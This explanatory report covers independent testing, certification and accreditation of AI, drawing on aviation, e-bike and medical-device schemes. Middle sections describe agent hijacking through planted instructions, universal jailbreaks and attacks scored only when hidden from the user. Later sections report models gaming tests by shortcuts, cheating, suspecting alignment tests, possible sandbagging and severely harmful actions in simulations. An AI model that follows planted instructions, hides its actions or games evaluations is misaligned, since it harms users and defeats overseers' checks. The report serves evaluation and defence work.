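# Independent testing and accreditation of AI systems, and the aviation model of accident reporting

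## Testing, certification and accreditation: who checks what

In independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI), outside organisations examine AI systems and the companies that build them. Accreditation means that another body has examined these testers and vouches for their competence. Food, electrical goods and company accounts have been checked this way for decades, but AI mostly has not. Since about 2020, researchers and governments have proposed, and in some cases set up, institutions to change that. Many of the proposals also draw on aviation, where separate bodies collect reports of dangerous events and investigate crashes so that the industry learns from what its inspectors missed.

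### The basic terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the settled vocabulary that professional product testers share. They call the whole activity conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines, in essence, as showing that something meets stated requirements. It can apply to a product, a process, a person, an organisation or a claim.

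Writers on AI use many of the same words, more loosely. An *assessor* is an organisation, independent of the company that built an AI system, that examines the system or the company. An *evaluation* tests what the system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its user. *Verification* is narrower, and means checking whether a single claim by the company is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a figure for the computing power used in training. The ISO/IEC vocabulary makes a further distinction that is useful for AI. Verification applies to claims about past events and results already obtained, while *validation* assesses whether a claim about an intended use is plausible. A company's claim that it ran certain tests before release can be verified, but a claim that its system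 is suitable for use in a hospital also needs validation and is much harder to settle.

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system or company against criteria set in advance. The auditor may use records, interviews and other evidence that the public never sees.

A test produces data, and someone must then decide whether the data meet the requirement and formally state the decision. *Certification* is such a statement made by an independent assessor about a system or a company. *Accreditation* is the same kind of statement about the assessor. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes the official definition of accreditation: a "formal demonstration of its competence to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks".

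### One product, from standard to accreditor

New York City's law on electric bicycles combines testing, certification and accreditation. It prohibits anyone from selling, leasing or renting out a powered bicycle unless an accredited testing laboratory has certified its electrical system to a safety standard called UL 2849, or to another standard that the city has set by rule.

Product certification starts with a standard, a document that sets out requirements and often the tests for them. The manufacturer sends samples to a private laboratory, which tests them by a written method and reports the data. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of laboratories and the validity of their results. A certifier then reviews the evidence, decides whether the product conforms and issues a certificate, usually with a mark for the label. Product certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A separate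 standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to certifiers of management systems, who check how a company runs itself, such as how it protects information, rather than what it makes. One firm may do both the testing and the certifying. Many schemes also include surveillance, in which the certifier examines samples taken from the market, because a manufacturer can change its battery supplier, for example, soon after certification.

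Accreditors examine laboratories and certifiers against the relevant standards. A2LA, an American accreditor, states that it meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, and that it has undergone peer evaluation. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditors attest to their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, and that peer evaluation, in which staff of similar bodies inspect one another, adds confidence. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the organisation of that name has been the single international authority on accreditation since 1 January 2026, replacing two older organisations. The system still depends on accreditors inspecting one another.

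The bicycle example also shows that the word "accredited" can mislead. DCWP, the city's consumer protection department, drew up a rule that accepts a laboratory if it is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 or ISO/IEC 17065, or takes part in a federal laboratory programme. In its comments on the city's rules, UL Solutions (2023) pointed out that the law requires certification, whereas ISO/IEC 17025 covers only testing and gives no assurance that a laboratory can certify anything. UL Solutions sells certification and so has an interest in this point, but it is correct, and Carnahan and Phelps make the same distinction. Accreditation is for a particular task, so it is useful to ask what an accredited body is accredited to do.

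A certificate is also limited to what its standard covers. UL 2849 concerns the electrical system, so a bicycle with bad brakes can satisfy it. Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element is also a hazard.

### Whose check, and of what

The ISO/IEC vocabulary sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product, such as a developer testing its own chatbot. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank trying out the chatbot before buying it. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

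Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Some of what AI companies call third-party assessment can therefore be first-party. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by other methods, and supplementing the developer's staff where it lacks expertise or capacity. Supplementary work may be valuable and expert, but it is first-party if the developer controls it. Government testers are also hard to classify. The ISO/IEC text lists regulators acting to protect consumers among its examples of second parties, whereas the AI literature generally counts a government institute that tests models as a third party.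 This difference is harmless as long as everyone remembers that a government may also be a customer.

Real schemes mix the categories. *Third Party Testing*, guidance from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains that an outside laboratory must test nearly all children's products in the United States, but the responsible firm then issues the certificate. In ISO/IEC terms, that certificate is a declaration (a first-party statement), though it rests on third-party evidence. Carnahan and Phelps regard a supplier's declaration as generally suitable where a failure would do little harm, penalties are adequate, or bad products can be taken off the market. A developer's published safety report on its own model is close to a supplier's declaration. How well it fits those conditions depends on the model. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but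 cannot recall one that the public has already downloaded.

Assessments also differ in what they examine. A *model* is the trained network alone. A *system* is the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and surrounding software. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer*, often a different company, puts it to use in a product or service. The same model may answer homework questions behind a strict filter in one product and delete files on a company's servers in another, so a deployer learns only part of what it needs to know from a test of the model. Brundage and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. They would extend the audit beyond the system to the company, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm inside a company that never releases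 it. Their proposal covers *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in which they include models up to a year behind the best.

### Aviation's division of labour

Certification is meant to catch faults before they hurt anyone, but it will miss some. In the United States, three agencies therefore share the work of aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates accidents. NASA receives confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and others. It does not regulate airlines, which makes it easier for people to report to it candidly. Proposals for AI include versions of all three functions: approval or audit by an outside body, investigation after something goes wrong, and a protected channel for reporting near misses.

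### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

Two of these functions appeared together in an early and influential programme. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, started from the complaint that dozens of AI organisations had published ethics principles, but none of the principles were binding and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company kept to its own. The report compared this with flying, where passengers' trust depends on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around an aircraft, and little on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

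One of the report's ten recommendations concerned third-party audits, and another concerned the sharing of AI incidents. The report argued for audits because developers have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data and details that would help criminals, but can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secure access could examine the private material and report on whether the developer's claims were accurate. The report left open whether the auditor should be an independent body with government-backed powers, a group of agencies within government, or a private expert organisation. A company might also audit itself and publish some of the results. The report acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI, and it asked only for a task force to study how to conduct audits and who would pay.

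Brundage and colleagues (2020) argued that incentives discourage companies from publishing their own failures, since a company that does so bears all the embarrassment but shares the lesson with everyone else. They suggested that a trusted neutral party collect the details under a non-disclosure agreement, remove the company's name and add the case to a common database. Outside examiners could then use the record of past failures to ask better questions.

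Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues published a second proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2021. It drew more heavily on aviation, and the group included a former chairman of the NTSB, two NASA researchers and an author from the reinsurer Swiss Re. They wanted independent audits to cover three things: an assessment of risks before a system goes into use, an audit trail that records what it does, and adherence to the rules of the place where it operates. The audit trail was their equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They added that a recorder is of little use without people who can interpret it, and that neither a standard recorder nor an established process for investigating AI accidents yet existed. They also called for mandatory publication of anonymised data, including near misses. This would go further than aviation,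 where, according to them, disclosure of individual incidents is voluntary and the public sees only analysis of the combined data.

The proposal relies on insurers, courts and government agencies for enforcement. An insurer could refuse to cover an unaudited system, a court could treat an audit as part of reasonable care, and an agency could require one in its rules.

The two proposals differ most over what an auditor would check a system against. Falco and colleagues envisaged pass-or-fail rules, which committees would draw from existing law and good practice in each industry. They had in mind automated systems with a defined job, in fields such as medicine, transport and financial trading. Such rules are at least conceivable for an infusion pump or a self-driving car, but a general-purpose model has no single job, and it is far from obvious what the pass mark would be. The 2020 report's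 looser approach of testing particular claims against evidence suits such models better, though it gives the public a less definite answer. By the end of 2021 the two approaches had begun to merge. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argued for third-party auditing and cited, as a recent concrete proposal, a scheme with the same three parts as Falco's.

### What developers check and publish themselves

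Most of the links in the bicycle's chain were missing or weak for AI in the mid-2020s. The Frontier Model Forum described the usual practice in August 2025. A developer's internal team tests whether a new model has crossed some threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors may take part, at the times and depths the developer thinks most useful, but the Forum said they complement internal work and do not replace it. This is reasonable, since internal teams know their systems best. The Forum also acknowledged that few outside organisations could do such work rigorously, and that results were hard to compare without technical standards for these evaluations. Brundage and colleagues (2026) were still recommending in January 2026 that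 someone set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI.

A company that tests its own AI system also profits from releasing it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that this conflict of interest can affect how a test is designed and interpreted, as well as how it is run. Outside scrutiny has already helped in some cases. Before some releases, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. But these arrangements were voluntary and involved only a handful of companies.

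Developers largely decide whether outside evaluators' results are published. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators with more access worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. The documents that companies release with new models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and often left out the methods. Readers could seldom learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company had softened or withheld a bad result.

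## Testing resistance to deliberate attack

The conditions of a test matter most when it measures how well a system resists attack. Someone who tries ten familiar tricks and someone who studies the system for a month can both report that they "red-teamed" it, meaning they attacked it to find its weaknesses, but the second report would deserve much more trust.

### Reliability, robustness and threat models

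Ordinary reliability is how often a system works properly in normal use. Testers measure it by collecting typical tasks and counting the failures. *Adversarial robustness* is how well the system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A very reliable system can still be easy to attack, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose a chatbot goes wrong only when it receives one string of words that no customer would type. A reliability test would almost certainly miss the fault, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

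Language models face two main sorts of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get help that the developer has prohibited, such as help with a weapon. In *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user through an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explained in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, that current agents are vulnerable because they generally receive trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as one combined input.

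A *threat model* is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. Testers need one before they begin, because calling a system "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. Almost any system can withstand a customer's casual attempts for five minutes, but an intelligence service with a spy on the developer's staff could probably defeat all of them. The threat model also determines how testers should behave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, advised in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that test prompts should reflect a user's inexperience if the concern is harm by an inexperienced person.

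*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit threat model for a public hacking competition. The attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. The attacker can see the conversation up to that point and knows exactly which harmful action to cause, but gets only one turn. Real attackers usually know less, so the paper describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is a little too strong, because the participants had limited time and modest prizes, and a criminal with more time and more to gain might find attacks that they missed.

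### From the claim to the retest

A robustness test should start from a written claim that the result could disprove. "Nobody can make our email assistant forward a private message just by sending it an email" is a much better claim than "Our email assistant is secure."

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which sets out three kinds of claim and the test each needs. For claims about a model's capabilities, testers should try to draw out its best performance. For claims about safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack that the threat model allows. For comparisons between models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. A result obtained for one purpose can mislead when used for another. OpenAI (2026) pointed out in August that some outside tests of hacking ability deliberately lower a model's safeguards,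 so the results do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves.

The next step is to specify the exact system to be tested. OpenAI emphasizes the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of information and lets it retry failed steps. A model may complete a long task in one harness but never in a simpler one. OpenAI therefore wants reports to list the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, the harness and the safeguards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a June 2026 article by a group that campaigns for outside checking of AI, likens testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

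Safeguards can greatly change a model's test results. In a June 2026 report on its new models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect such tasks and pass them to the older model. An assessor who tested only one of the new systems could badly misjudge the other.

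Testers then attack the system. They should study the particular system and adapt their attacks as they learn. CAISI tested agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. This version resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had not designed them for those.

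Skilled people are good at inventing attacks, while automated methods can try huge numbers of variations with little work. A serious test uses both and reports how much effort went into each. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which performance rose by up to 59% when the testers increased the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Performance was still rising at 100 million, so the score showed only what the model could do on that budget. Too large a budget can also mislead, by making an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be if carried out by the attacker in the threat model.

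Testers usually summarise the result as the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that make the system do what it should not. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could try attacks privately, look at the agent's responses and submit only the promising ones for judging. The data contain 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission. The team reports the rate per try, which is reasonable, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which rate each one uses.

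An average can also hide the most serious failures. CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely, as did the damage a success would do. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, and these successes were serious because they make many other attacks possible.

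Someone has to read samples of what the system did during a test before anyone relies on the score. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.4 by the evaluator METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts in the test, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A fault in the test can also make a system look safer than it is. For instance, an agent cannot leak a file by email if the simulated email program is broken.

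Finally, after the developer repairs what it can, the testers need to rerun the old attacks to check that the repair works and that later changes have not undone it. They also need to try new attacks, because CAISI's experiment shows that resistance to old attacks may reveal little about resistance to new ones. OpenAI reported doing both for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, by retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had strengthened its safeguards against hacking misuse at each launch since February, and one of those improvements covered more of the jailbreaks that automated attackers had found.

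### What a clean result can show

If testers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. When none does succeed, the highest plausible value of *p* (the 95% upper bound) is the one that makes this probability 0.05, which is just under 0.003, or 0.3%. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success.

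At 10 million uses a day, a bound of 0.3% still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the testers cannot tell from this test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, they would need to make about 30 million attempts without a success.

A low success rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. An attacker with a simple script can easily make that many attempts unless the developer notices and closes the account.

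Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which real attacks do not satisfy. A thousand variations on one idea may teach a tester little more than a single attempt would. Even a varied set of known attacks can only bound the success rate of similar attacks. A tester who had used only the old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have run them a million times and estimated their success rate very precisely at 11%, with no indication that new attacks would succeed 81% of the time.

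The failure rate can jump once an attacker finds something that works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. A little over 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then built a test set from that data, which achieved success rates of nearly 100% across all the agents. A developer can use the 3% figure to judge roughly how hard it was to find a working attack, but the figure near 100% is more relevant to a user whose attacker has already found or bought one.

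These calculations can also overstate an attacker's chances. When CAISI repeated each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks evidently remained hard however often the testers tried. The calculations still show how little a test with no successful attacks proves, but they are not reliable forecasts.

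Aviation has a far more demanding target. In its guidance for large aircraft, the FAA asks manufacturers to show that any given type of catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

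Manufacturers therefore rely on the design as well. They measure how often individual parts fail, show that no single failure can bring the aircraft down, and calculate how often several parts would fail together. Two independent units that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software does not wear out, so the authorities look mainly at how carefully the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked it.

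This method does not transfer well to an AI system under attack. Nobody can yet predict a large neural network's behavior from its design, as engineers can for a hydraulic system. Backups are also less independent than they look, since an attacker can target all of them at once. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several model families. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that different models may share a weakness in how they follow instructions. If so, a second model that monitors the first may well be vulnerable to the same attack.

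### What outside attackers found in 2025 and 2026

The competition behind these findings is one of the largest published robustness exercises. The security company Gray Swan ran it with UK AISI and several AI developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models. Eighteen scenarios involved agents using ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer screen.

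An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the message. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic, because few people read the full log of an agent's actions.

Attacks succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models in the contest and employees who co-wrote the study, which is a conflict of interest, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants. The ranking is also only approximate, because a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes and participants chose which models to attack. Ten of the models ran with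 their step-by-step reasoning switched off, although customers may well use them with it on. These problems are still unlikely to explain all of the seventeenfold difference between the lowest and highest rates.

Attackers succeeded at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of ideas when it closed. The 2025 competition had been larger, with nearly 2,000 participants between 8 March and 6 April, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Its participants also found successful attacks against every system.

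UK AISI has instead measured robustness to jailbreaks by how long an expert needs to break the safeguards. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding one for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Getting answers to prohibited biology questions took 10 minutes with one leading model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and would not have shown this fortyfold improvement.

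Safe testers already measure security by the effort a break-in takes. A TL-30 rating means that expert testers with specified tools could not break into the safe within 30 minutes of working time. Buyers understand that any safe can eventually be broken into, and that a rated safe provides time for a guard or an alarm to respond.

The fortyfold improvement was also confined to biology, one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects. It attributed most of the difference to how much work a company had done on its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the results of both competitions suggest the same. The institute cautioned that getting an answer out of a model does not show that the answer is correct or that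 a novice could use it.

UK AISI's expert attackers had a similar result in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that they found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests the company supplied for the test. OpenAI concludes that a claim that a system withstands expert attack needs testing by experts using their own tools. Weaker testing could support only a narrower claim, such as that the system resists simple prompts.

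### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods become less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. A language model might learn similar behavior in training and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. It gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model answered correctly anyway, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But Apollo also read the model's written reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the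 goals its developer intends. The figure was 0% in comparison samples. Forkast reported that Apollo later found such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

These figures make good behaviour weaker evidence, because a model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test. They do not show that either model cheated, and the nearly perfect scores in the GPT-5.5 test are the opposite of what a model underperforming on purpose would produce. UK AISI had reported in December 2025 that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but that nobody had yet caught one doing so spontaneously in a test run. Its detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

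It is difficult to hide a test from the AI system being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sealed test environment had named the institute, despite steps to conceal where the agent was. The agent also inferred the identity of one staff member and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This problem affects some tests more than others. A jailbreak attempt looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so distinguishing between them gives a model little advantage. Hijacking tests are more affected, since an agent may act more cautiously when its inbox is full of obviously invented emails. Tests of what a model would do of its own accord are the most affected, so they need realistic surroundings and some way to check how the model interpreted them.

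### Is the science too young for certification?

In October 2024 UK AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, though it still considered them valuable for checking companies' claims and helping developers improve their systems. Its later findings support its caution about certification. It has since found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it reported testing in 2025, and cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

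There has been progress on method, with UK AISI (2026) reporting in July that an international network of government testing institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice. But the network was still discussing how to evaluate agents, and in October UK AISI was still setting out how it would work with industry to develop technical best practice for frontier developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise presents its advice on disclosure as groundwork for standards that do not yet exist.

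UK AISI used "certification" to mean confident assurance that a system is "safe". In December 2026, as in 2024, nobody could give that assurance for a frontier model under attack. But a certificate can cover much less. The electric bicycle certificate covers only the electrical system, and a requirement for an AI system could be just as limited.

Fathom argues for going ahead with independent verification because the public cannot rely on developers to evaluate their own systems. This is a fair point, since companies will keep releasing models whether or not the science is ready. But Fathom also wants verifiers to establish that a system poses no threat of catastrophic harm, which no number of failed attacks could do. Verifiers who promised this would repeat the mistake UK AISI warned against.

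A more modest certificate might read: "In November 2026, eight specialists spent 400 hours attacking version 3.1 of this email assistant, set up with the tools and filters that customers receive. They could send it emails but had no other access. They made it forward a private message in two of 5,000 attempts. The developer has fixed both faults, and the same team could not break the repaired version in a further 100 hours. This result lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters, or if a new kind of attack appears." An assessor could know that every sentence in it is true. The certificate would also help a company choose between two assistants, if it covered the way the company plans to use them.

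The reasons for ending the certificate early are close to those UK AISI gave in 2024 for retesting a system: major updates, new tools and outside discoveries, including new ways around safeguards. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A 2025 finding that a model had withstood a human expert's attacks for seven hours could therefore become outdated even if the model did not change.

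New versions can differ considerably from old ones, for better or worse. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic saw severely harmful actions in about 80% of one set of simulations with Mythos 5, but in about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The company warned that the simulations do not predict behaviour in real use. Even so, a certificate for Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.1.

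Those two versions came out about three months apart, while UK AISI said in 2024 that its most thorough tests could take several weeks. Repeating those tests for every update would be expensive and would often finish too late. Assessors could instead run quick automated tests after small changes and bring back the human experts only after large changes or when the quick tests find something unusual. UK AISI already used tiers like these, with automated tests that took a few days, but acknowledged that it did not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the thorough ones. Until that is known, assessors should let certificates lapse early.

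## Stating the conditions under which a system may be used

A certificate for an email assistant can be short, because the assistant has one job and the worst likely outcome is a leaked message. A certificate for a system used in a hospital would need to be longer, because even an accurate test score can mislead anyone who applies it to patients unlike those in the test.

Suppose an AI assistant sorts patients by urgency. In a test, it flags 90% of the urgent patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 patients are urgent, it flags 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, so 69% of its flags are correct. A telephone advice line adopts the same assistant, but only 10 of every 1,000 callers are urgent. It flags 9 of them along with 99 others, so only 8% of its flags are correct, and the staff would soon learn to ignore it.

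A system's safety also depends on the people around it. In the emergency department, the assistant misses 20 urgent patients in every 1,000. An experienced nurse who looks at everyone might catch 15 of them, while a receptionist might catch none. The purpose matters too, because a test of how well the assistant orders a queue is little evidence of whether it could safely decide who goes home. An assessor therefore needs to state the *conditions of use*, meaning the purposes, users, settings and safeguards for which the result holds.

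### Limits on aircraft, medical devices and automated cars

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. The manufacturer proposes the limits. For example, an application for an engine must include proposed operating limitations, under a federal rule reproduced in training material from ARSA (2026), a trade association of aircraft repair stations. The approved limitations become part of the certificate, according to the rule reprinted in Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 21.41*. Pilots find them in the flight manual, which gives maximum speeds and weights and may prohibit flying into known icing. The limits bind pilots mainly because a separate operating rule requires them to obey the manual, and the FAA can suspend the licence of a pilot who doesn't.

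A manufacturer that makes a major change to the design must get the FAA to amend the certificate, or get a new one if the change is extensive enough. Other companies can alter the aircraft too, for instance by fitting a cargo door, if they obtain a supplemental type certificate, which the federal regulations on eCFR also count as a design approval. They must show that the altered aircraft still meets the requirements. A long series of amendments can hide how much has changed. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Its new flight-control software, which the FAA did not fully understand, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

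A medical device's *intended use* is the purpose that its manufacturer claims for it in labelling and advertising. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for that use and can act against a manufacturer that promotes a different one. It generally leaves doctors free to use the device in other ways, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. This freedom often helps patients, but it means the limits restrict manufacturers much more than doctors.

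A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which its developer may want to retrain every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will handle the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

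For automated vehicles, the limits form the *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer defines the domain and lists conditions, such as snow or fog, that the vehicle cannot handle reliably. The manufacturer must also certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside the approved area, so a passenger cannot override this limit the way a pilot can exceed a speed limit in the flight manual.

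The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces the limits. It can shrink the fleet, the area or the hours of operation, require a safety driver, or suspend the permit. A manufacturer needs approval before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or removes a restriction such as the one on fog. For most vehicles, the manufacturer must first drive 25,000 test miles throughout the new domain. The list of changes that need approval does not include new versions of the driving software, although the software largely determines whether the car is safe. AI certificates should require approval for new versions of the system.

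### A certificate for a triage assistant

Hospitals call sorting patients by urgency *triage*. A certificate for an imaginary triage assistant might look like this:

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, running on the model version of 14 September 2026, with the instructions and filters used in the test. It can read patient records but cannot order tests, book beds or discharge anyone. |
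| Permitted task | Suggesting one of five urgency levels for adults who walk into an emergency department, based on a nurse's notes and vital signs. |
| Excluded patients | Anyone under 18, pregnant patients, ambulance arrivals and anyone with missing vital signs. |
| Human checks | A triage nurse examines every patient and records an urgency level before seeing the suggestion. The more urgent of the two levels applies. |
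| Evidence | 12,000 past visits to four hospitals. Of the 600 patients who needed immediate treatment, the assistant put none in the two least urgent levels. |
| Monitoring | Every month, the hospital reviews all patients whom the assistant put in those two levels and who died or entered intensive care within 48 hours. It sends the findings to the developer and the assessor, and stops using the assistant if there are two clear errors in a month. |
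| Expiry | 30 November 2027. |
| Changes that void it | Any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools; a new group of patients; the end of the nurse's check; or a change to another system that supplies the assistant's data. |
| Changes allowed | Screen layout and staff accounts. |

The evidence is good, but by the rule of three, the true rate of these dangerous errors could still be as high as about 0.5%. A department that sees 2,000 patients a year who need immediate treatment could have up to ten such errors a year, so the certificate also requires a nurse.

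The nurse records a level first because people tend to shift their answer towards a computer's once they have seen it. This makes the assistant a second opinion, so it will save little of the nurse's time. A vendor who promises that the hospital can manage with fewer nurses is offering a different system, which needs its own test.

Each exclusion reflects a gap in the evidence. For example, this test included no children, whose normal heart rates differ from those of adults. Staff can easily forget exclusions on a busy night, so the software should enforce as many as it can, as California's cars do. It can refuse to suggest a level for anyone whose date of birth makes them under 18. The nurse still has to ask about pregnancy, because the software cannot detect one that nobody has recorded.

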